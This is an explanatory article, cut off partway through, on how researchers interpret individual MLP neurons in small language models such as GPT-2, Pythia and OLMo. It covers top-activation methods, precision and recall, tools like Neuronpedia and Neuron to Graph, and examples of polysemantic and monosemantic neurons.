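# What individual neurons in small language models respond to, and why many resist a clean description

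## What is a neuron in a language model, and what counts as understanding one?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer contains hundreds to millions of small units called neurons, and each neuron outputs a single number, its activation, at each token. A neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

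One old way to interpret a neural network is to study its neurons one at a time. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, collect the excerpts that activate a given neuron most strongly, and check whether one concept covers them all. A few neurons do fit one concept, such as those that activate on French text and little else. In ordinary small models, though, the excerpts for most neurons show either several unrelated patterns or no consistent one, and researchers still disagree about why.

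Research on individual neurons belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks in terms people can understand. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code makes little sense until one knows what its variables stand for. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the blocks containing neurons also hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

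### From one token to the next

GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and stores a list of 768 numbers for each, called the token's embedding. When the current token is "Barack", its embedding becomes the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer adds to the vector twice. The attention block comes first. Its 12 heads carry information over from earlier tokens, so the vector at "Barack" can come to reflect, say, that the text is a news report. Then comes the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as the feed-forward block), which works on each token's vector separately. If x is the vector on entering the layer:

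x_mid = x + attention output
x_next = x_mid + MLP output

Before each block, a normalisation step recentres and rescales the vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get 50,257 raw scores, called logits, one for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes them as one term for each attention head, one for each MLP block and one for the original embedding. The embedding's term can only express which token tends to follow which. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives "Barack" followed by "Obama" as an example of what this term seems to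 capture.

Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, differs from this layout by running its attention and MLP blocks in parallel on the same input. Its first-layer neurons therefore receive information about the current token only.

### The neuron itself

An MLP block is a large number of neurons working in parallel. Each neuron has a vector of input weights w_in, a single number b (the bias) and a vector of output weights w_out. Given the normalised residual stream x, it computes

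a = σ(w_in · x + b)

and adds a · w_out to the residual stream. The dot product w_in · x is large when x points the same way as w_in, so the input weights and the bias decide which inputs make the neuron fire. The output weights decide what happens when it does. The block's whole output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, plus a constant.

In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a neuron with input weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Its weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A second neuron, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a weighted sum of about −3.02 for the same inputs.

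Each neuron then applies an activation function, σ, to its sum. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the two neurons output 0.666 and 0. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smoothed ReLU defined as z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU turns 3 into almost exactly 3, −3 into almost exactly 0, and −1 into about −0.16. Its output never falls below about −0.17, and for most purposes its positive outputs are the interesting ones.

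This does not hold for many newer models. Llama, OLMo and Gemma use gated neurons, which have two input vectors:

a = Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x)

Swish, z/(1 + e^(−z)), is another smooth relative of ReLU. (Gemma uses GELU instead.) Since w_in · x can take either sign, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and there are four possible sign combinations. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) shows how much the combination can matter, using a neuron from the last layer of OLMo-7B. The neuron's output weights point almost exactly along the direction that raises the logit of "again". In 67.7% of cases, the gate value was positive and the other value negative, which makes the activation negative, and the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The connection with "again" appeared only when both values were negative, which makes the activation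 positive and happened 17.34% of the time. Many of the strongest of these cases fell on tokens like "once", where "again" was a likely continuation. A tool that listed only the largest positive activations overall would have shown cases where both values were positive, in which Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern.

The small models that most single-neuron studies use have ungated neurons, which is one less thing to worry about. Four of these models come up again and again:

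| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total | Activation function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's one-layer model | 1 | 512 | 512 | ReLU |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 2,048 | 12,288 | GELU |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 | GELU |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 6,400 | 307,200 | GELU |

The one-layer model comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), and the figures for GPT-2 small come from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). GPT-2 XL is included because Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write descriptions of its neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI's announcement of that work covers all 307,200 neurons.

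Neuron counts in other papers may differ from those here, because some papers use "neuron" for any coordinate of any vector in the network. For example, *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Pythia-70M with 512 neurons per layer, which is the width of its residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for values that come directly out of the activation function and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension". There is a good mathematical reason for this distinction.

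### Why the neuron directions are special

Suppose an MLP block had no activation function and only multiplied its input by one matrix and then by another. One could rotate the vector between the two multiplications and build the opposite rotation into the second matrix. Every "neuron" would then hold a different number, but the output would be exactly the same, so no set of axes would be more meaningful than any other.

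The activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron's value separately. If two neurons have weighted sums of (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation therefore changes what the network computes. Interpretability researchers say that the neurons form a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the network's operations single out.

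In theory, the residual stream has no such axes. Every block reads from it and adds to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream along with all those matrices would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream, such as the 300th, to mean anything.

In trained models, however, some coordinates of the residual stream can behave unusually. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates took extreme values at some point, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They then trained models with random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models had no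 such unusual coordinates and performed essentially as well, so a transformer doesn't need special axes there. They provisionally attribute the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight. This is a side issue for work on single neurons, but it shows that an argument from architecture can miss what training produces.

A privileged basis makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that each meaningful property of the text gets its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal counterexample. If two properties each have their own neuron and their directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both properties. The properties still lie at right angles and no information is lost, but someone inspecting either neuron alone would see a confusing mixture. *Toy Models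 of Superposition* (2022) describes another reason a neuron may respond to several properties. In what is called superposition, a network may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a combination of neurons.

### One feature or several

Researchers call these properties features. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this token is part of a Python program". Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues settle for a property of the input that most humans would recognise. Bricken and colleagues use the word for a direction in the space of activations, which may not have a ready name in English. Much of the research relies on the hope that these directions match properties humans would recognise.

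A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to exactly one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. In the standard example from a language model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in the one-layer model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. It is hard to think of a concept that covers these four kinds of text but excludes most others.

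Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in *Softmax Linear Units* that a neuron's seemingly unrelated triggers may share something deep that people do not notice. Their example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cat heads, cat paws and the fronts of cars. Some neurons that looked incomprehensible did become obvious once someone found the right hypothesis. Still, they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things together. In the case of citations and Korean, that explanation seems right to most people who have looked.

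Showing that a neuron is monosemantic is harder still. Gurnee and colleagues report that the neuron that fires on French text also fires on French names in non-French text, and that many neurons that fire on program code stop firing inside code comments. These cases may be exceptions, or the real features may be slightly different from "French" and "code". They also note that a second feature might be so rare that no random sample of text would contain it. Ruling that out would mean searching billions of tokens, so in practice "monosemantic" means that nobody has found a second feature yet.

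### What a good description has to get right

Bricken and colleagues set out tests for claims such as "this neuron detects Korean text". They wrote the tests for the units that a sparse autoencoder (a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active features) extracts, but several apply equally well to neurons. One is specificity, or whether the text is usually Korean when the neuron fires. Another is sensitivity, or whether the neuron usually fires when the text is Korean. The neuron from the one-layer model would fail the specificity test even if it fired on every Korean token in the dataset, because it also fires on citations and HTTP requests. Bricken and colleagues consider specificity more important than sensitivity for ruling out polysemanticity.

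A third test is whether the neuron's effect on the model's output fits the description. A Korean neuron, for example, should make Korean tokens more likely. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes between a neuron's inputs and its effects. A description can be taken as a claim about inputs, meaning that the neuron fires on all and only the strings that refer to the concept. It can also be taken as a causal claim that the model's handling of the concept depends on that neuron, which only an experiment that changes the neuron's activation can test.

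Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, with six levels of claim about a feature. At the first level, the activations carry some information about the feature. At the second, a decoder of a stated kind can read its value accurately, and at the third, researchers can recover the direction in which the network stores it. The upper three levels concern use. At the fourth, a reconstruction of the layer can replace the original without changing behaviour. At the fifth, an intervention on the feature changes behaviour in the expected way, and at the sixth, the account predicts the results of experiments that weren't used to build it. Passing one level does not guarantee passing the next. A set of excerpts that all look Korean is evidence about when a neuron fires, but it doesn't show whether anything later in the model depends on that neuron.

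### Why researchers start small

The obvious reason is size. One person could look through the one-layer model's 512 neurons in about a week. At the same pace, the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied in 2023, with about 524,000 neurons, would take almost twenty years.

A neuron's effect on the output is also easier to calculate in a one-layer model. Only a normalisation step and the unembedding follow the model's single MLP block, so a neuron's effect on the logits is very nearly proportional to its activation. Multiplying w_out by the unembedding matrix, with a small correction for the normalisation, gives the amount by which the neuron raises or lowers each token in the vocabulary, without running the model on any text. Bricken and colleagues call these numbers logit weights. One neuron in their model responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the tokens it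 promotes most include many Russian and Korean ones, as one would expect from its inputs.

Bricken and colleagues also chose a one-layer model because it probably has fewer features to find and takes so little compute that they could train it for far longer than usual, on 100 billion tokens. They acknowledge that the near-linear path to the output, which makes the model easier to analyze, also makes their results less likely to carry over to deeper models. In GPT-2 small, multiplying a third-layer neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives only the neuron's direct effect on the output. The nine later layers take what the neuron has added to the residual stream as input, and they may amplify, cancel or transform it.

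## How do you find out what makes a neuron fire?

Researchers usually start by collecting the text excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) did this for 160 neurons in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. The top excerpts for one neuron in the sixth layer included troops leaving "their bases", aircraft attacking "the Australian base" and bombers heading for "Japanese bases". The annotator described the pattern as military text that ends in "base" or "bases".

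### The procedure, step by step

1. Choose a corpus, preferably the text that the model learned from or a sample of it.
2. Run the model on the corpus and record the neuron's activation at every token.
3. Rank the excerpts by their highest activation and keep the top k, where k is typically between 16 and 32.
4. Display the excerpts with each token shaded according to its activation, which makes it easy to see where the neuron fires.
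5. Form a hypothesis about what the excerpts share.
6. Write new sentences that should make the neuron fire if the hypothesis is right, and others that should not, and run the model on them.

A program can cover every neuron in the model in a single run by keeping a running list of the best k excerpts for each neuron and discarding the rest. Llama 3 8B, a fairly large model, has 458,752 neurons. In *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, collecting the top 32 excerpts for each neuron from 4 million examples took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor and produced more than 14 million excerpts.

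Step 5 depends on judgement, so Geva and colleagues set rules for it. Each annotator, a graduate student in language processing, read a neuron's top 25 excerpts and listed every pattern that appeared in at least three of them, a minimum meant to exclude coincidences. The annotator also noted which excerpts contained each pattern and whether it was shallow (a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (a repeated topic). Only one person annotated each neuron, so the results don't show how often two annotators would have agreed.

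Step 6 matters because several hypotheses usually fit the same excerpts. The "base" neuron might respond to the word in any sense, to military installations under any name, or only to the word when it means a military installation. Three test sentences would distinguish these: "The pilots returned to the base", "The runner returned to the base" and "The pilots returned to the airfield". If the neuron fires only on the first, it responds only to the word in a military context.

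In a more ambitious test, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*) gave a language model short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a large open model. From these descriptions, the language model wrote passages that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard to do with a badly wrong description, but could still be done with one that was too narrow.

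### Choices that change the result

You can only see a neuron fire on text that is in the corpus. Gerstner and Schütze used about 20 million tokens from Dolma, a training dataset whose makers meant it to contain only English and program code. A neuron like the one that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean would seem to respond only to the first three there. The mix of texts also matters, and a neuron that looks consistent in one corpus can look quite different in another. Using the model's own training data reduces the problem, and Gerstner and Schütze chose the OLMo model partly because its training data are public.

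The larger the corpus, the more extreme the top examples are. If a neuron fires on 1% of the tokens in a 20-million-token corpus, it fires 200,000 times, and a reader who is shown the top 16 excerpts sees only 16 of those.

Excerpt length limits which patterns can be found. Geva and colleagues split their text into single sentences to make annotation easier, which rules out any pattern that depends on an earlier sentence. Gerstner and Schütze allowed up to 1,024 tokens. Researchers also choose how much of each excerpt to display. The Llama 3 snippets show 32 tokens before the peak activation and 31 after it, so a trigger 50 tokens before the peak would not appear.

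The tokens after the peak are worth showing, even though they cannot have affected the activation because these models process text from left to right. In the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to have several unrelated functions. The neuron was often firing just before the word "boat", but the tool had missed this because it only looked at earlier tokens.

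Duplicates are another problem, since public text is full of copies. If a neuron fires on a phrase from a software licence, its top 20 excerpts may be 20 copies of the same licence. These amount to one piece of evidence, and nobody can tell from them which part of the licence matters. Gerstner and Schütze let each text appear only once in a top-16 list, even if it has several very high activations. This stops a single document from filling the list, but 16 copies of that document could still fill it.

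The first token of a text also needs special care. In many transformers, the residual stream is far larger there than anywhere else, almost regardless of what the token is, and some neurons reach their highest activation there. Their top examples are then the opening words of unrelated documents. Gerstner and Schütze begin every text with the same end-of-text marker, so a neuron's activation at that position is identical in every text and the artefact is easy to recognise. *Neuron Persona Library* is a hobby project that pushes single neurons of Qwen3-8B up or down and records how the model answers "Who are you?". It leaves out the first token when it measures the typical size of the residual stream.

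You can rank excerpts by their peak activation, as in step 3, or by their average. Suppose one 100-token excerpt has a single activation of 9 and zeros elsewhere, and another has an activation of 2 at every token. The first ranks higher by peak (9 against 2) and the second by average (2 against 0.09). Ranking by peak suits a neuron that responds to particular words, while ranking by average is better for one that stays active through a whole passage, such as a neuron for French text or program code.

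### Checks beyond the top examples

The top examples come from only one end of a neuron's activation range, so a researcher should also look at random samples from the rest. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, a set of tools for small models such as GPT-2 small, does this by grouping a neuron's excerpts into bands, for example the top 0.1% and the bottom 50% of activations. If a hypothesis holds in the top band but fails in the next one down, it is too narrow or wrong.

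The bands can follow percentiles, as here, or fractions of the neuron's maximum. The choice makes a big difference for a neuron that is silent on 99% of tokens, because 99 of its 100 percentile bands contain only tokens on which it doesn't fire. Bands defined as 10–20% of the maximum, 20–30% and so on would show more of its weak firings. Cammarata notes that percentiles are more common, probably because they are easier to think about.

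The inputs that make a neuron fire weakly are often loosely related to those that make it fire strongly. Cammarata gives the example of a Donald Trump neuron that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. The Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether such a neuron has one meaning or several depends partly on how weak an activation one counts.

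Some evidence suggests that the weakest activations have little effect on the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in their Qwen model have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. This is a good reason to give strong firings more weight, at least in models of that kind, but it doesn't justify stopping at 20 excerpts, since the top 3% of a corpus of 20 million tokens is 600,000 tokens.

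Deleting words from an excerpt one at a time shows which ones affect a neuron's activation. Geva and colleagues did a simple version of this with 1,600 neurons, 100 from each layer. They removed the first token, the last token or a random one from each neuron's top 50 excerpts. Removing the last token affected the activation more than removing the first. This effect was weaker in the upper layers, which fits with their finding that neurons there respond more to topics than to particular words.

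Deleting a token also shifts every later token one place to the left. Replacing it with a neutral filler token avoids this. If a is the neuron's original activation and a_masked is its activation after the replacement, the importance of the replaced token is

importance = 1 − a_masked / a

If the activation falls from 5 to 1, the token has an importance of 0.8. If it falls only to 4.5, the importance is 0.1. This test misses redundant context. In "The army sent its soldiers back to the base", either "army" or "soldiers" might be enough to establish the military setting. Removing just one would then barely change the activation, so both words would seem unimportant. The effect would appear only after removing both.

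These checks all start from text on which the neuron fires, so they cannot find cases where the concept is present but the neuron does not fire. To find those, the researcher collects instances of the concept without looking at the neuron, such as every mention of a military base in the corpus, and then checks how many of them make the neuron fire.

### An invented example

Suppose a neuron's top examples are all first-person pronouns such as "I", "my" and "we". In a sample of 10,000 tokens, 200 are first-person pronouns. The neuron fires on 150 tokens, and 120 of these are first-person pronouns. These numbers are made up.

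| | First-person pronoun | Other token | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron fires | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Neuron is silent | 80 | 9,770 | 9,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of firings that fit the description, 120/150 = 0.80. Recall is the share of pronouns that make the neuron fire, 120/200 = 0.60. (These are the specificity and sensitivity tests from the previous section, expressed as numbers.)

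The top examples would have shown neither kind of error. Suppose the 30 wrong firings are weak ones, on tokens like the numeral in "World War I". The 20 strongest firings could then all be pronouns, and the neuron would appear to have a precision of 1.00. The 80 missed pronouns might mostly be "us" and "our". The neuron's activation on them is close to zero, so they would not appear in the top 20 either.

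Small random samples would have been enough to raise doubts. Ten tokens drawn at random from the 150 firings would include, on average, two that aren't pronouns, and the chance of drawing none is only about 10%. Ten pronouns drawn at random from the 200 would include, on average, four on which the neuron does not fire.

Overall accuracy is a poor summary here because pronouns are so rare. The neuron's firing or silence agrees with the description on 9,890 of the 10,000 tokens, or 98.9%, but a neuron that never fired would score 98.0%. The figures also depend on what counts as firing. If the researcher raised the threshold until only the 40 strongest firings counted, and all 40 were on pronouns, precision would rise to 1.00 and recall would fall to 0.20.

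Many papers use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires. "First-person pronoun" then predicts 200 firings, of which 120 are real, so its precision is 0.60 and its recall is 0.80. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses this convention in an example about an image model with a neuron that fires only on pets. The description "animal" gets perfect recall, because every image that fires the neuron shows an animal. The description "dog" gets perfect precision, because every dog fires the neuron. Both descriptions are wrong, and only a measure that counts both kinds of error can distinguish them from "pet".

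Two common measures do this, and each has the same value under either convention. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.69 for the pronoun neuron. Intersection over union divides the number of pronouns on which the neuron fires by the number of tokens that are pronouns, make the neuron fire, or both. For this neuron it is 120/230 = 0.52.

### Neuroscope, Neuronpedia and GLUScope

Several websites collect top examples for researchers. In 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published Neuroscope, which has a page for every neuron in a range of language models. Each page shows the 20 texts on which that neuron's peak activation is highest. Gerstner and Schütze point out that Neuroscope gives little other information and does not cover newer models.

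Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, combining data from OpenAI and Neuroscope. At first the site collected explanations of neurons from the public, but *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* describes a shift towards sparse autoencoders. The site has since returned to neurons, and a November 9, 2026 post on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, reported 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

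A page on Neuronpedia shows top activations, the tokens whose logits rise most, and the activation density, which shows how often different activation levels occur. It also has a box for testing new text, so a reader can do step 6 of the procedure without writing code. One Neuronpedia page for a sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-2 small draws on only 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total, so a trigger that occurs once in a million tokens would turn up about three times.

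Neither site was originally designed for gated neurons. GLUScope, which Gerstner and Schütze released in 2026, separates a gated neuron's activations by the signs of the gate value and the value it multiplies. For each of the four sign combinations, it reports the frequency and the average and extreme activations, and shows the 16 strongest examples. It also has separate lists for each of the two values.

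For the "again" neuron from the previous section, activations reach 3.48 overall but never exceed 1.58 when both values are negative, so an ordinary list of top examples would miss the revealing cases. Running the model on 20 million tokens took about five days on one A100. The website covers only a few selected neurons, but the activation data are public, and anyone can generate a page for another neuron in about a minute or less.

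*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a similar case from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron promotes the token "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

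### Neuron to Graph

With all of these tools, a person or a language model still has to work out the pattern. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) automated the token deletion and substitution tests and turned the results into a small program that predicts when the neuron will fire. They tried it on a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. The model uses SoLU, an activation function that discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once and seems to make them easier to interpret.

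One neuron in their model fires on "except" when it follows a word such as "everyone". Suppose that one of its top examples contains "By midnight everyone except the captain had left". (The sentence is invented, but the steps are the real ones.)

1. *Prune the context.* The program finds the token with the highest activation, "except", and discards everything after it and everything before it. It then puts the preceding tokens back one at a time until the activation reaches at least half of its original value. Here, "everyone except" might be enough.
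2. *Measure importance.* It replaces each remaining token with a filler and calculates the importance score given above. "Everyone" gets a high score.
3. *Substitute words.* It masks "everyone" and asks DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, for likely replacements. It runs each new version through the original model and keeps those with at least half of the previous activation. "Nobody except" might survive where "happy except" does not.
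4. *Build the graph.* It stores the surviving sequences as a tree that runs backwards from the activating token. Important tokens become nodes, while unimportant ones become wildcards that match any token. The end of each branch holds the neuron's activation for that sequence, as a fraction of its maximum.
5. *Predict.* For each token in new text, the program looks for a branch that matches the token and what comes before it. If it finds one, it predicts the stored activation. Otherwise it predicts zero.

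In an earlier version of the paper, *N2G* (2023), Foote and colleagues set the cut-off for an important token at a score of 0.75, which they chose by experiment.

To test the graphs, Foote and colleagues built each neuron's graph from ten of its 20 Neuroscope texts and used it to predict the neuron's firing on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation was more than half its maximum. Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on one Tesla T4, a fairly modest graphics processor.

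They compared the graphs with two simpler methods. A token lookup predicts the highest activation it has seen for a token and ignores the context. A five-token lookup requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly as well. Precision and recall here treat the graph as the prediction, and layer 0 is the first layer:

| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Token lookup F1 | Five-token lookup F1 |
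| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both alternatives in every layer, but they get much worse with depth. In layer 5, on average, only 38% of the firings they predict are real. Foote and colleagues think this is because neurons in later layers respond to more abstract concepts, which many different words can express. For example, a neuron in layer 3 that responds to software licensing has a much more complicated graph than a typical neuron in layer 0. Neurons in later layers also depend on more context. One in layer 4 depends on the phrase "category: reptiles" and on an "idae" (as in "Gekkonidae", the gecko family) that can be some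 distance away.

Oddly, the five-token lookup's recall rises from 0.13 in layer 0 to 0.26 in layer 5. Foote and colleagues attribute this to later neurons needing longer, more specific context. Duplicated text may also contribute, since an exact run of six tokens shared by two texts often comes from the same source. If so, duplicates could also explain some of the graphs' success, because the texts used to build and test the graphs come from the same list of 20.

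A more basic limit, which Foote and colleagues acknowledge, is that all of the test's text comes from the neuron's top examples, so the scores don't cover weaker activations. The graphs also match exact tokens, so they can list individual military words but can't represent "any military word".

The graphs are easy to search and compare by computer. Foote and colleagues searched for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as trigger, and found a neuron that seems to respond to almost any token in a repeated sequence. They also found 60 pairs of neurons whose triggers and context both overlapped by more than 90%, including a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4 with identical graphs. Some neurons' graphs fell into separate pieces. One graph had three pieces, for a Dutch phrase built around "betrokken", the English "a fun, over the top" and the Swedish "kollegers berättigade".

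## Which neurons turn out to have a clear meaning?

Before transformers existed, researchers had already found neurons with clear meanings in recurrent language models, which read text one step at a time and carry a running state forward. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues described neurons that tracked line length, brackets and quotation marks. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found one that tracked sentiment. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis cite both results and report neurons in transformers that respond to particular words and others that respond to position in the text. Other studies have found neurons that respond to grammatical classes, languages and topics.

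### Pronouns, verbs and adjectives

Some of the clearest examples come from a model with 1 million parameters. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained small models on short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. They ran 20 of these stories, about 8,000 tokens, through this eight-layer model and looked at the tokens that activated a given neuron most. To avoid cherry-picking, they examined the first two neurons in the second-to-last layer and the first neuron in the layer before it. Neurons within a layer are in arbitrary order, so this is as good as choosing at random.

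Eldan and Li say the first neuron fires on pronouns that are the subject of a sentence. The sentences that activate it most include "I don't know, Lucy" and "I turned off the water to fix a pipe". All six sentences they print have "I" or "we" as a subject, although many sentences in the stories start with "she" or "they". "First-person subject" therefore looks like a better description than "subject pronoun".

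The second neuron fires on what Eldan and Li call the action in the sentence. Four of its six sentences contain "push" or "pushed", and the other two contain "kicked" and "come". This could be a neuron for actions in general, for verbs of motion, or mainly for pushing. The third neuron fires on adjectives such as "delicious", "smelly" and "scary". They also looked at the neuron with the highest activation in the whole model, which seems to fire when a story first introduces its main character ("One day, a girl named Amy...").

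They call this evidence preliminary, and I agree, because they didn't test the neurons on new sentences or count the pronouns and adjectives that the neurons missed. They also found no apparent role for two neurons in GPT-2 XL, but they used the same 20 children's stories, which would not have activated a neuron that responds to legal documents or program code.

Larger models have neurons for grammatical classes too. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues labelled text with spaCy, a program that marks parts of speech and grammatical roles. They found neurons in GPT-2 medium (24 layers) that fire selectively on negation, plurals or particular verb forms. Voita and colleagues found a neuron in OPT-66B, a much larger model from Meta, that detects "he", "him" and "himself", with or without capitals.

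The class of words a neuron responds to often doesn't quite match a standard grammatical category. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues examined two verb neurons in Pythia-6.9B. One fires on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles in phrases like "the book written by her". The other fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Someone who saw only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly might well have labelled them "passive verbs" and "verbs".

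A model can also handle a grammatical class without any known neuron for it. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied how Pythia-70M chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "the men in the park". They trained sparse autoencoders on the model and found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for producing a plural verb. When they removed these features from the subject's tokens, the model switched to singular verbs. The corresponding singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Because they studied autoencoder features, their result doesn't show whether Pythia-70M also has a plural neuron. The two are easy to confuse on Neuronpedia, where a label such as "first-person pronouns" may describe either a neuron or an autoencoder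 feature.

### Neurons for a single word

A neuron that fires on one word is easier to check, because a program can count every occurrence. Voita and colleagues did this for OPT models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active, and nobody has to choose a threshold. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it met two conditions:

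- It fires at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens is present.
- Its tokens account for at least 95% of its firings.

In the previous section's terms, recall and precision must both be at least 0.95, whatever the surrounding text. This test is much stricter than reading 20 excerpts, although it used only about 5 million tokens. In OPT-66B, 5,351 neurons pass, which is a small share because a single layer has more than 35,000 neurons. Most detectors cover several forms of one word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling".

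Detectors in different layers mostly cover different tokens. No layer of OPT-66B has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover more than 10,000. Larger models have more token detectors than smaller ones, and more neurons that detect particular sequences of two or three tokens.

The output weights of more than 80% of the token detectors point away from the tokens that trigger them. The "school" neuron, for example, promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", which could plausibly come next, and suppresses "school" itself. Voita and colleagues think these neurons help clear the current word out of the residual stream, which has to represent the next word by the final layer.

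Other neurons respond to a token only in a particular context. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found three neurons that fire on the token "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. None fires on "die" in the other two languages or in English. They found similar neurons for the character "<" in Python, in chat logs and in HTML or XML. In a smaller model, a single neuron seemed to respond to many German tokens that look English. They believe such neurons split into more specific ones as models grow.

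These neurons come from models with 16 to 64 layers that use the SoLU activation function. Elhage and colleagues say they could not find most of these kinds of neuron in their ordinary models. They describe this part of their work as informal exploration and don't report how often the "die" neurons break the rule.

Their best-supported case comes from a one-layer SoLU model. One neuron appears to fire on base64, an encoding that turns data into long strings of letters and digits and is often found in web addresses. Judging by its logit weights, the neuron promotes mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and suppresses common English words. Both its inputs and its effect therefore support a simple rule that if the text is base64, the next token probably is too. The same model has a neuron for text in capitals and another for a number followed by a comma, as in "12,000".

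### Neurons for the language or topic of a passage

The French neuron in Pythia-70M is probably the best-known clear neuron in a small model. Gurnee and colleagues found it in 2023 with a method called sparse probing, which starts from a concept and searches for the neuron:

1. Collect passages and label them, here by language. The passages came from the proceedings of the European Parliament.
2. Run the model and average each neuron's activation over each passage.
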